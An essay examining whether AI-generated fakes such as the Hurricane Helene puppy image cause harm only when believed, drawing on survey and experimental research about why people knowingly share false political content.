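# Does harm from synthetic media require belief, or only a pretext?

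## What it means for a fake to do harm without being believed

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI. Public concern about them dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Since then, researchers and lawmakers have mostly described the danger as deception, in which a viewer takes a fake for a real recording, believes something false, and acts on it. The usual defences of detection software, fact-checks and labels suit that description because they tell people that an item is not real. Whether they are enough depends on how much of the harm requires people to believe the fake, which can be hard to determine, as a case from October 2024 shows.

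### The girl with the puppy

Just after Hurricane Helene flooded parts of the south-eastern United States and killed more than 220 people, X users shared a picture of a crying girl in a life jacket, sitting in a boat on the floodwater and holding a puppy. An image generator almost certainly produced it. In uncropped copies, the girl's left hand has only four fingers and her skin has an unnatural gloss, according to Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024).

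The picture seems to have started on Patriots.win, a pro-Trump web forum, according to Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy*. Buzz Patterson, a conservative columnist, posted it with the caption "Our government has failed us again," and Senator Mike Lee of Utah posted it with "Caption this photo." On 3 October Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, wrote that the picture "has been seared into my mind" and that her heart hurt.

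Other X users soon corrected Kremer's post with a community note, which X displays beneath the post. *Fake images of hurricane survivors have become a bizarre meme*, NBC News Clone's reworked copy of an NBC News story, reproduces the note's wording. The note's writers called the image AI-generated and listed the signs: the sheen, a green boat that disappears, and a man in the background who seems to lack a limb. Lee deleted his post, but Kremer kept hers. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, adding that she was leaving it up because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through right now." The post was still up on 8 October, when Travis (2024) recorded it in *Fact Check* for the fact-checking site Lead Stories.

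Whether the picture had to be believed to do whatever harm it did depends on whose belief we mean, and there are at least three people it could be.

It can be unclear whether the person sharing a fake believes it. Lee's deletion is equally consistent with having thought the photograph was real and with not wanting to be caught sharing a fake. Reporters described other sharers in opposite ways. Futurism, a technology site, described Patterson and the activist Laura Loomer, who passed his post on, as fooled. 404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the ‘Fuck It’ Era of AI-Generated Slop* describes Kremer as saying she knows the image is fake and does not care, though she said only that she did not know where it came from. She may well have believed the girl was real on the morning she posted the image and stopped caring by the time she defended the post, which never changed.

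Share counts do not show whether people believed a fake. *Tweet, but Verify* (2013), an early study of hurricane pictures on Twitter, found that fake pictures were shared at least as widely as real ones, with a median of 261 shares against 216. But it acknowledges that users may have shared the fakes because they thought they were real, or to laugh at them or question them.

An audience can be deceived by a picture that its sharer doesn't believe, or see through one that its sharer thinks is real. Huo (2024) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season*, that posts with the puppy picture drew millions of views. Many who saw it were moved, and many Republicans among them were angry at the Biden administration's disaster response. Others looked at the hands for signs that it was fake.

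The third person is an onlooker who judges the sharer. This onlooker may know that the picture is fake and still have to decide whether Kremer made an honest mistake. If she did, she deserves some sympathy; if she did not, the onlooker may conclude that she wanted an excuse to attack the government. The judgment depends on what the onlooker thinks the sharer believed, so a picture that convinces neither of them can still shield the sharer from blame if the onlooker thinks a sincere person could have fallen for it. This protection is called social cover. Kremer got little of it. Within days, as Hurricane Milton hit Florida, people were mocking her with parodies, including one of an alligator comforting a crying girl in a boat, which Daily Dot reproduced with a description of a Trump ally "duped" by AI.

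### Deepfakes, cheap fakes, belief and pretext

Writers use the word "deepfake" loosely. The philosophers Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, use it for a recording that maps one person's face or voice onto another's body. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, includes any synthetic media that use deep learning to superimpose or generate someone's likeness. Here a deepfake is any synthetic media that depict a real person or event realistically but falsely. By this definition, the puppy picture is a deepfake of a real flood, even though the girl in it is not a real person.

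A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, such as a recording that has been cut or slowed, a staged scene, or real footage with a false caption. The term comes from *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* by Paris and Donovan, who also list Photoshop and lookalikes as techniques. Their point was that successful visual deception has never needed advanced technology.

To believe something, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to take it to be the case or regard it as true, and a person can do that without ever having thought it over. A belief also typically disposes its holder to act as if the claim were true, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Suspicion is weaker, since someone who suspects that the puppy picture is real, or that it is fake, leans one way but leaves the question open. An indifferent person has no view and feels no need of one. Kremer's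 "it doesn't matter" expresses indifference, which differs from disbelief because someone who disbelieves has at least looked into the matter far enough to reach a verdict.

What the person believes also matters. Kremer had stopped vouching for the photograph, but she plainly believed that hurricane victims were suffering, and that there were "people going through much worse" than the girl. A person can give up an image and keep the claim it illustrates. Arguments about whether a fake "was believed" often go wrong because one side is talking about the picture and the other about the claim.

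A pretext is a reason someone gives for doing or saying something they already wanted to do or say on other grounds. The reason may be true or false, and the person may even believe it. To test whether a fake served as a pretext, we can ask whether the person would have wanted the same thing if the fake had never existed. This is usually very hard for an outsider to determine.

### How deception got into the definition

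Most researchers treat deception as part of what "deepfake" means, which makes the question of harm without belief harder to see. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) examined 826 peer-reviewed publications from 2017 to 2025 and found an explicit or implicit definition in 659. Of those, 624 (94.7 per cent) covered deceptive uses and 110 (16.7 per cent) covered non-deceptive ones, but only about 5 per cent dealt purely with non-deceptive uses. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers manually reviewed 120 in which its reasoning and verdict were inconsistent.

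The figures show where the field's attention has gone, but they depend on how Liu and colleagues divide intent into two categories. Deceptive media are meant to mislead people about authenticity, while non-deceptive media serve legitimate purposes and are openly artificial. A fake that is openly artificial but vicious fits neither category. Papers on non-consensual pornography were classed as deceptive, although the men who order such videos know they are fake. So some of the 94.7 per cent may reflect a habit of classing every harmful use as deceptive, which is the assumption at issue.

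In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor warns against tying deepfakes "too closely to deception", because doing so hides both good uses of the technology and wrongs that have little to do with any intent to deceive.

### Five routes to harm

A fake can do harm in at least five ways, and a single fake may take several of them at once.

1. *Deception.* A viewer takes the fake for real and acts on it. In 2019 fraudsters with a cloned voice took roughly £200,000 from the head of a British energy firm, in one of the cases that Cavedon-Taylor lists.
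2. *Expression and coordination.* People post a fake to show a feeling, a loyalty or a hostility, and they find out in the process who is on their side. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda at Georgetown University, told Huo that such images work as "a way to signal interest and support for a candidate", and that campaigns can then pick them up and join in.
3. *Pretext.* Someone who already wanted to punish, exclude or attack a person or group cites the fake as the reason.
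4. *Influence on viewers who know.* A video can leave its viewers with harmful associations about the person in it even when they do not regard it as genuine, as the philosopher Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, argues.
5. *Injury to the person shown.* The fake degrades its subject, or forces the subject to respond to it, whatever anybody thinks of its authenticity. "Deepfakes do not have to trick anyone in order to be harmful," Rini and Cohen write.

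### The case that somebody must still believe

Only the first of these routes requires belief by definition. But a critic can reply that the other four also depend on someone's belief at some point, and this objection is stronger than it may seem.

Even fakes that people share as a form of expression may depend on someone's belief. The philosopher Regina Rini has argued that fake news goes viral only when it finds credulous people willing to share it. *Beyond Belief* (Harris, 2023) reports her argument and only partly accepts it. The Helene picture fits her account fairly well, because Kremer announced her indifference after the image had already spread in posts that presented it as a photograph. Few people can have mistaken the pictures of Donald Trump cuddling cats and ducks, which flooded X in the same election season, for news photographs. But those pictures followed a baseless claim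 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and some people believed that claim even if they didn't believe the images.

The critic who says harm requires belief can cite a real case involving a pretext. In 2016 someone cut a word from a speech by Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, the governor of Jakarta, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran itself. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. Rini and Cohen use the case to show how a false recording can license unjust treatment, and they say explicitly that it did so for those who believed it, while others did not believe it. Even a pretext that its own author disbelieves must seem like a reason to somebody, so somebody must find it believable, or at least find it believable that the author believes it. How strongly they must believe is an open question, and very weak belief could be enough.

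The dispute over whether a fake can influence viewers who know it is fake is partly about what "belief" means. It is more useful to say that a person does not believe an item if she judges it false when asked and has no reason to hide her opinion. Researchers can then test whether the item changes her conduct anyway, so *Video on demand* makes a claim that experiments could refute. If believing something instead means being disposed to act as if it were true, then a viewer who avoids a man after watching a video she knows is fake believes the video to some degree. That definition makes influence without belief impossible, which seems to settle the dispute too quickly.

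The view that harm requires belief is hardest to defend when the injury is to the person shown. Rini and Cohen imagine a faked video of a politician having sex with a pig. Most people realise that it is probably fake and laugh along, but they drop hints and wear costumes wherever the candidate goes, until the candidate has to deny it on live television. A critic will object that "probably" leaves room for belief, since nobody calls a press conference to deny something no voter finds credible. Rini and Cohen answer that being made to speak is itself a harm, even if everyone accepts the denial at once. One might add that people did not have to believe the video to laugh at it.

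Kirkpatrick goes further, using a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman in which the fake has no audience but its maker. A man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman on a system that guarantees that neither she nor anyone else will ever learn of it. Nobody is deceived, but Kirkpatrick holds that the man still wrongs her by usurping her authority over her own image. This is a claim about wrongs, which he distinguishes from harms, and he admits that readers who share the intuition and readers who don't are at a stalemate.

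A broader version of the critic's view concerns public knowledge as a whole. The literature usually separates three kinds of damage: deceived viewers, recordings that no longer count as evidence, and a general loss of trust. Staab (2023) argues in a student thesis, *Making Sense of Deepfakes*, that all three are rooted in deception. One test of this claim is propaganda that does not seem designed to convince. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, the Kremlin and its media outlets put out several incompatible explanations, including an attack by Ukrainian jets and a NATO attempt on Vladimir Putin's plane. No one could accept them all, and Harris concludes that the aim was to stop people from believing the truth. If so, the harm does not require a false belief, but it still involves belief, because the audience loses a true one.

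Real incidents seldom settle whether harm requires belief, because it is so difficult to find a fake that nobody believes. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a crude deepfake of Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The mouth was out of sync with the face, and in the last line the fake Trump called the video itself fake. Rini and Cohen note that some commenters on the party's Facebook page still took it for real. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the Chinese authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post carried an AI label. It is unclear from the detention whether viewers missed the label, or read it and spread the alarm anyway. Researchers would have to ask people what they think of an item, and separately observe what they do with it, to distinguish the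 two.

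## How often people share what they think is false

Researchers can separate belief from sharing by asking one group whether headlines are accurate and another whether they would share the same headlines. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues did this in August 2019 for *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), with about 1,000 Americans who said they would consider sharing political content. Each participant saw 36 headlines that had circulated on social media, half of them true and half false. One of the false ones read "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests". Among Republicans, 15.7 per cent of those asked about its accuracy called it accurate, while 51.1 per cent of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it.

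There was a similar gap for other headlines. Participants rated 18.2 per cent of the false headlines that suited their own party as accurate, but would consider sharing 37.4 per cent of them. Even if people shared every such headline they believed, belief would explain less than half of the sharing.

Someone can share a headline without believing it because she never considered whether it was true, so the rest of the sharers did not necessarily know they were spreading falsehoods. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked how important it was to share only accurate news, and the most common answer was "extremely important".

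### Inattention, confusion and preference

Pennycook and colleagues consider three explanations for why people share false headlines. Some people think the headline is accurate. Some don't stop to consider its accuracy, and would not share it if they did. Others realise it is false and share it anyway, because they care more about something else than accuracy, such as helping their party.

The supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* expresses the difference between inattention and preference as a formula. For a headline whose only attraction is that it suits the sharer's politics, the value of sharing it comes to

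U = −a₁b₁F + a₂b₂P

where F is how false the headline is and P is how well it suits her politics. The b terms are how much she cares about each of these. The a terms are 1 if she is thinking about that feature at the moment and 0 if she isn't. The higher U is, the likelier she is to share. If preference explains the sharing of falsehoods, b₁ must be much smaller than b₂. If inattention explains it, b₁ can be as large as b₂, but a₁ is often 0, and the headline's falsity drops out of the sum. The researchers fitted a fuller version of this model to two of their experiments. They estimated that participants who had received no reminder considered accuracy 40 per cent of the time in one and 60 per cent in the other, and they found no evidence that participants cared more about politics than about accuracy.

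A separate experiment in August 2017 quantified each explanation. The researchers recruited 710 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and based their main analysis on the 398 who said they would ever share something political on Facebook. Participants saw 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 false, and rated how likely they would be to share each one on a six-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a control group, which did only this. The others also rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale immediately before deciding whether to share it. The researchers counted any answer from "slightly likely" upwards as sharing, and "somewhat accurate" or "very accurate" as belief.

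Suppose the control group shares 100 false headlines. A second group of the same size sees the same headlines but rates each one's accuracy before deciding whether to share it, and this group shares only about 49. The other 51 are shared through inattention. Inattention can't explain the remaining 49, because the second group had to consider accuracy. Sharers rated 33 of those accurate, which counts as confusion. They rated the other 16 inaccurate and shared them anyway, which counts as preference.

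In general, if C is the proportion of false headlines that the control group shares and T is the proportion that the second group shares, then:

- inattention is (C − T) / C, or 51.2 per cent;
- confusion is T / C, multiplied by the fraction of the second group's false shares that the sharers rated accurate, or 33.1 per cent;
- preference is T / C, multiplied by the fraction that they rated inaccurate, or 15.8 per cent.

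These estimates are fairly imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 11.1 to 21.5 per cent for preference, 25.1 to 42.4 for confusion and 38.4 to 62.0 for inattention, and the difference between inattention and confusion is not statistically significant. The researchers thought of this analysis only after running the experiment, which they had preregistered for a simpler test. But they recruited participants in two rounds, and analysing each round separately gave similar results.

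### What the 16 per cent leaves out

The subtraction assumes that people in the second group shared less because they had thought about accuracy. Some may have held back because it is embarrassing to tell a researcher that a headline is false and then that you would share it. The calculation would wrongly count them as inattentive. Others may have rated a headline "somewhat accurate" because they wanted to share it, and would wrongly count as confused. Both errors would make the figure for preference too low. Careless answers would make it too high, because someone who clicks at random will often rate a headline inaccurate and then share it. The researchers also deliberately kept inattentive participants in the sample.

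Some independent evidence supports the inattention explanation. In three other experiments, Pennycook and colleagues began by asking participants to rate one unrelated headline, supposedly as a pretest for another study. This cover story gave participants less reason to feel embarrassed about what they shared later, but they still shared fewer false headlines than people who had not done the rating. The drop was largest for the least plausible headlines.

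The 16 per cent figure is also a proportion of everything the control group shared, including the 51 in every 100 headlines that they shared without thinking. Of the 49 that people shared just after judging them, they thought 16, or about a third, were false. That third is a better guide to what people do once they have a reason to ask whether an item is real. A community note should push the proportion higher, because it reduces confusion as well as inattention. Those who kept the puppy picture up after reading the note, as Kremer did, either knew it was fake or did not care.

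Pennycook and colleagues leave open what inattentive people believe, which matters a great deal to whether fakes need belief to spread. Inattentive people may have no view about the headline, in which case about two-thirds of the false headlines shared in the experiment were shared by people who did not believe them. Or they may assume that a headline is true until something makes them doubt it, in which case 84 in 100 were shared by people who believed them, at least weakly.

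The experiment also weights every sharing decision equally, so it cannot measure how many people each post reaches. A senator who knowingly posts one fake may show it to more people than thousands of confused users do.

The decisions were also hypothetical. The headlines that people say they would share tend to be the ones that people actually share, but not necessarily for the same reasons. Pennycook and colleagues studied real behaviour in a field experiment with 5,379 Twitter users, but did not ask what users believed about the items they posted. After receiving a message asking about the accuracy of one headline, users chose better sources when they retweeted without comment, but not when they added their own words. This suggests that inattention mostly affects quick reposting, and matters less when someone writes her own caption, as Kremer did.

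Finally, the participants saw news headlines, which contain claims that can be true or false. When Senator Lee posted the puppy picture with the words "Caption this photo", he made no claim that participants could have rated for accuracy. Later experiments found the same gap between what people rate as accurate and what they would share, but they also used headlines, this time about COVID-19.

### Habit and real clicks

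Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that many people share false news out of habit. Likes and comments reward people for posting, and after enough repetition they share automatically when they see a headline with a share button. The researchers measured habit by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking". In their first experiment, which had 200 participants, the 15 per cent with the strongest habits accounted for 37 per cent of the shares of false headlines. In another, they estimated that people with strong habits would share 16 per cent of the headlines that went against their own politics, which is hard to explain if people share only to support their side.

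One of their experiments, with 839 participants, provides a rough check on the 51 per cent figure for inattention. Some participants rated the accuracy of all 16 headlines before deciding which to share, while others made their sharing decisions first. Rating the headlines first reduced the sharing of false ones from 13 to 9 per cent. By the same calculation, (13 − 9) / 13, inattention accounts for only about 31 per cent of the sharing. But after rating all 16 headlines, these participants may have stopped thinking about accuracy by the time they decided what to share.

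Handley-Miner and Metskas raised serious doubts about these numbers in a 2025 audit for Transparent Replications, a project that checks recent psychology papers (*Report #12*). They found that almost all the percentages were predictions from a statistical model, although the paper presented them as counts of what participants did. For strongly habitual people, the predictions differed from the real counts by 15 to 24 percentage points. The paper compares these people with a "weak habit" group that could not exist, because its members would have had to score 0.87 or lower on a scale that starts at 1. The auditors also recalculated how well people chose what to share, counting each true headline shared and each false one withheld as a correct decision. By this measure, people with the strongest possible habits would do only 3.6 percentage points worse than those with the weakest.

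Ceylan and colleagues reject most of these criticisms and say they have replicated their results many times, including in studies with better quality checks. The audit does not undermine the more modest claim that people who share a lot of news also share a lot of false news. But someone who shares a headline out of habit, before she realises what she is doing, has not judged it false. Habit therefore seems to be one reason people fail to pay attention, more than an alternative to inattention.

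A study that recorded real clicks gave a higher estimate of knowing sharing. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, Unfried and Priebe (2024) showed a false article claiming that a vaccine causes infertility to 5,307 Facebook users in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. About 52 per cent said they were willing to share it, but only 13.8 per cent clicked the button to do so. Later in the survey, participants rated how true the article was from 0 to 4. The researchers classed sharers who rated it 2 or less as deliberate, and 37 per cent of sharers did so.

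However, a score of 2 is the midpoint of the scale, so the 37 per cent includes people who were unsure, as well as people who shared the article without thinking and only considered whether it was true when surveyed. The published percentages still imply that people who believed the article were about twice as likely to share it as the rest (about 19 per cent compared with about 9 per cent).

### People who admit it

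A simpler method is to ask people whether they share things they think are false. Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues surveyed 2,001 American adults in May and June 2022 for *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* (2023), using a sample designed to match the census on sex, age, race, education and income. Fourteen per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false".

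Buchanan, Perach and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, asked a stricter question, whether people had ever shared a political story that they "thought AT THE TIME was made up". In four samples of between 113 and 627 people, 10.1, 11.9, 9.1 and 13.3 per cent said yes. The sample with the lowest figure consisted entirely of 2020 Trump voters. Between 16 and 26 per cent said they had shared a story that they later found out was made up.

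People who admit to having shared news they thought was false at some point may do it very rarely. Buchanan and colleagues also asked two of their samples about the past month, and only about 2 per cent said they had shared news they thought was made up. A further 3 to 5 per cent said they had shared news they knew was exaggerated.

The 14 per cent in the survey by Littrell and colleagues is a proportion of people, while the 16 per cent in the headline experiment is a proportion of shares, so the first figure does not confirm the second. The people who admit to knowingly sharing false information could be responsible for half of all false posts if they post constantly, or for almost none if each of them did it once.

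The wording also matters, because someone who thinks a story "may be false" also thinks it may be true, and she may share it to find out. *No one is immune to misinformation*, a study of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, found that 24 per cent were willing to share possible misinformation. When the researchers asked why people had shared things they were unsure about, 38 per cent said they wanted a second opinion.

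People may also answer dishonestly. Some will deny doing something that makes them look bad, and others will admit to it as a joke. Littrell and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but reply that similar proportions of people admit to other kinds of lying, and that in earlier studies people who admitted to lying also tended to lie more in behavioural tests.

But the survey's results give some reason for doubt. The people who said they shared falsehoods also reported more political violence and more volunteering at elections, and they had warmer feelings towards Trump, Biden, both main parties and Vladimir Putin. Some people may really be like this, but respondents who agree with whatever a survey asks would give the same answers. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished very quickly, which would have removed some of these respondents but probably not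 all.

### Whether people mean what they tell a survey

Most of these estimates depend on people reporting their beliefs honestly. Respondents sometimes give an answer they don't believe to show support for their side, which is called expressive responding. This is usually hard to detect, because someone showing support gives the same answer as someone who is sincerely mistaken. In January 2017, the political scientist Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks of the polling firm YouGov found a question on which a sincere mistake was very unlikely.

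Two or three days after Trump's inauguration, Schaffner and Luks showed 1,388 Americans two photographs labelled A and B, according to IFLScience. One showed the crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and the other showed the visibly smaller crowd at Trump's. They asked some participants which photograph came from which event, and the others which one had more people in it. Schaffner and Luks reported in Good Authority that one in seven Trump supporters asked the second question chose the emptier photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of nonvoters. If 2 or 3 per cent of any group will misread the question or click the wrong answer, then about 12 per cent of Trump supporters gave an answer they could see was false. Many of them had probably already seen the photographs in the news and knew what the question was really about.

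Ross and Levy published a replication in 2023. More Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph, and the researchers took this as support for expressive responding, according to PsyPost (2024). The effect was smaller than in the original study, according to *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. This may be because people cared less about the size of the crowd by then.

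Expressive responding seems to explain much less of the belief that the 2020 election was stolen. Most people who told surveys that it was stolen appear to have meant it, although some only suspected it. Those who were confident tended to give the same answer when researchers asked them again later. People are not usually this consistent about a political falsehood, and they were not about Trump's earlier claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Consistent answers are better evidence against guessing than against expressive responding, since a loyal supporter can give the same insincere answer for years. But direct tests have found expressive responding on some questions and not on others. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, describe the debate as ongoing and add that researchers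 have rarely considered whether the meaning of these answers changes over time.

If the people who share false headlines resemble those who chose the emptier photograph, some of the 33 headlines counted as confusion were shared knowingly, but if they resemble the people who think the election was stolen, the 33 were mostly sincere mistakes. Sincere mistakes seem more likely for headlines, because nobody can tell from a headline alone whether the police arrested 500 migrants. A crude deepfake is more like the inauguration photograph, because some people who insist it is real can presumably see that it is not.

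### A range for knowing sharing

Between 9 and 14 per cent of Americans in these surveys admit to sharing political information that they thought was false or possibly false, and about 2 per cent admit to sharing made-up news in the past month. Knowing sharing probably accounts for between a tenth and a third of all sharing of false news about politics and health. The lower figure is the bottom of the confidence interval in the headline experiment. The upper figure allows for people who hid their willingness to share or claimed a belief they did not hold, and is slightly below the 37 per cent that Unfried and Priebe reached by including people who were unsure. The lower half of the range has better support if "knowing" means that someone judged the item false before sharing it.

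The proportion could easily be higher for AI images and video. Most people who posted pictures of Trump cuddling cats and ducks must have known the pictures were artificial, but they may not have thought they were sharing anything false. If a survey asked whether they had ever shared a "made up" news story, many could honestly say no. To count them, researchers would have to ask both whether they thought the picture was a real photograph and whether they believed the claim it illustrated.

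## Why people share what they doubt

On 15 July 2024, the day Donald Trump chose JD Vance as his running mate, an X user wrote that Vance had described having sex with a couch in his memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*. The post gave page numbers, but the book has no such passage. The Associated Press published a fact-check, then withdrew it, saying it had not gone through the usual editing. Three weeks later Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, told a rally that he couldn't wait to debate Vance, if Vance was "willing to get off the couch and show up". By then many people repeating the story must have known it was made up.

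Researchers have proposed several reasons why people share stories they doubt, including dislike of the target and a wish to please friends or cause trouble. Most of these reasons have a rival explanation, which is that the sharer does believe the story. Few studies have asked the same people both what they believed about an item and why they shared it, so it is hard to choose between the explanations.

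Someone who is unsure whether an item is true may share it because it might be. *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), a study of adults with low socioeconomic status, found that participants saw passing on warnings about scams and physical dangers as a moral duty, even when they had not verified them. This can be reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in ten chance that a warning about a scam is genuine. If a genuine warning would save her family £500 and a false alarm would waste £5 worth of their time, forwarding it gains them £50 on average and costs them £4.50. The participants also described regretting sharing false items and trying to correct the record, so they evidently cared whether what they shared was true. The wish to warn others does not explain why people shared the story about Vance and the couch, since it warned of no danger.

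### Hostility to the other party

The best-known evidence that people share false news out of political hostility comes from real posts. In *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 2,300 American Twitter users about their feelings towards each party, and measured their political knowledge and how analytically they think. With the users' permission, they then collected 2.7 million tweets and compared the links with lists of websites known to publish false stories, as three of the researchers describe in Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*. Only 3,269 of the 85,344 links to national news sites, about 4 per cent, led to one of these websites.

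Users who disliked the other party were much more likely to share these links, especially Republicans who disliked Democrats. Knowledge and analytical thinking made little difference. The researchers concluded that partisans seek material that makes their opponents look bad and care little where it comes from.

Republicans shared more false news than Democrats, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because of the news available to each side. They measured the tone of more than 500,000 headlines from 2016 to 2019 and found that only the pro-Republican false-news sites consistently described Democrats more negatively than Republicans. A Democrat who wanted a harsh story about Republicans could find one in the mainstream press. The Trump presidency may have given reporters more to criticise, so the harsh coverage was not necessarily a sign of media bias.

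The study does not show that these users doubted what they shared. The researchers classified websites, not individual stories, and a site that has published false stories may also publish true ones. They also did not ask users whether they believed what they posted. Someone who hates Democrats may, because of that hatred, believe every bad story about them, and share the stories because they believe them. Later surveys by some of the same researchers give this explanation some support, since party loyalty had a larger effect on which rumours people believed than on which ones they were willing to share.

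The study also does not rule out inattention, the explanation that Pennycook and colleagues favour. A person can be good at analytical thinking and still share a post within seconds, without analysing it.

Hostility also predicted how much people shared from mainstream sites that suited their side. It therefore seems to better explain why partisans share news that hurts their opponents, whether true or false, than why they would share something they thought was false.

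These results are only correlations, and the researchers told PsyPost, in *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter*, that they were reluctant to make strong causal claims. Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, tested the causal claim by trying to make people less hostile. In May 2021 they asked 785 Americans who share political content on Facebook or Twitter to play a game with a fictitious stranger from the other party. In each of two rounds, the stranger supposedly decided how much money to give the participant, who received three times that amount and chose how much to give back. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either $8 or nothing in each round, and told them that their party was one of the stranger's reasons for the decision. Participants then rated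 from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share a mixture of true and false headlines.

The participants who had received money became less hostile, by about as much as hostility in the United States had grown over the previous seven years. But they were no less willing to share false headlines. Their average rating for willingness to share was 0.117 points higher than the other group's (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.28).

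This is fairly good evidence that a small reduction in hostility does not reduce the sharing of false news. It is weaker evidence about people who hate the other party, because the game changed feelings by only 0.15 of a standard deviation. If the effect is proportional to the change in hostility, a drop of a full standard deviation could reduce sharing by about 0.3 points (0.05 / 0.15) and still be consistent with the result.

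### Friends and followers

Someone may also share a story because of who will see it. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) first examined 1,308 of the Twitter users from the earlier study, who had estimated their followers' politics. Users who thought their followers agreed with them posted more links to real news that favoured their own party.

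The results for false news were inconsistent. In the researchers' main model, using one published list of false-news sites, a one-standard-deviation increase in how like-minded a user's followers seemed was associated with 70 per cent more links to false-news sites favouring the user's party. With another list, it was associated with 53 per cent fewer, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The average user had posted only 0.39 links to false-news sites, probably too few to measure the effect reliably.

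Marie and Petersen then ran two experiments in which participants imagined belonging to a Facebook group about one of their hobbies. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group of mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans, and the second experiment added a politically mixed group. In the first experiment, 1,735 people rated how likely they would be to share political stories with the group. They were more willing to share stories that suited their own party, including false ones, when most of the group belonged to that party.

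The second experiment, with 1,637 people, simply asked whether they would ever share each story. The difference between a friendly and a hostile group depended on the kind of story:

| Story that suits the participant's party | Increase in willingness to share with a friendly group |
|---|---|
| True, does not attack the other party | 17 percentage points |
| True, attacks the other party | 13 points |
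| False, does not attack the other party | 10 points |
| False, attacks the other party | 6 points |

The description of the group may have exaggerated these effects. Telling participants that the members "really praise those who agree with them" is close to telling them what the experiment was about, and Marie and Petersen acknowledge that some participants may have cooperated.

The second experiment also asked people why they would share a story. The most common reasons were that it was true, that it supported their moral convictions and that the group could help to check it. On average, people slightly disagreed that they would share a story to be liked or to mobilise the group. They may have been reluctant to admit wanting praise, since their answers changed with the audience. With a friendly group, they gave more weight to being liked, by 0.44 of a standard deviation, and slightly more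 to mobilising others, but the same weight to the story being true.

People may believe many stories and share the ones their friends will enjoy, which would explain all of this. An audience would then affect which beliefs people express, without making them express anything they doubt. Marie and Petersen say they cannot tell whether participants believed the false stories, and that the default interpretation is that participants thought the stories were true or "plausible enough".

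### A wish for disruption

A few people are willing to share hostile stories about both parties, including the one they support. Dislike of the other party cannot easily explain this. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, attribute it to a desire to tear down the political order and gain status in the process. They measured this "need for chaos" by asking how much people agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Most people did not agree. In the first of eight American surveys (10,921 participants in total), the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

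In five of the surveys, participants saw rumours that had circulated widely online. One claimed that Barack Obama was running a "shadow government" to bring down Trump, and another that a Republican tax bill had stopped Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, from covering cancer treatment. People whose need for chaos was one standard deviation higher were about 10 percentage points more willing to share the rumours, whichever party the rumours attacked.

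Another analysis comes closest to showing that people with a high need for chaos share rumours they do not believe. Participants chose the rumours they were "most motivated to share" from two lists and then gave their reasons. Those with a greater need for chaos were more likely to say that the rumours would mobilise others against groups they disliked or would amuse their friends, and less likely to say that the rumours were close to the truth. But these differences were only 3 or 4 percentage points for each standard deviation in need for chaos, and everyone had to choose rumours, including people who would never share one.

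Some people spread claims they know are false. After the July 2024 assassination attempt on Trump, someone posted a made-up name for the gunman with a stolen photograph of an Italian sports blogger, apparently to harass the blogger. According to VOX-Pol's *Some online conspiracy-spreaders don’t even believe the lies they’re spewing*, the post had over 300,000 views on X, and other people repeated the claim. Most of them probably did not know it was false.

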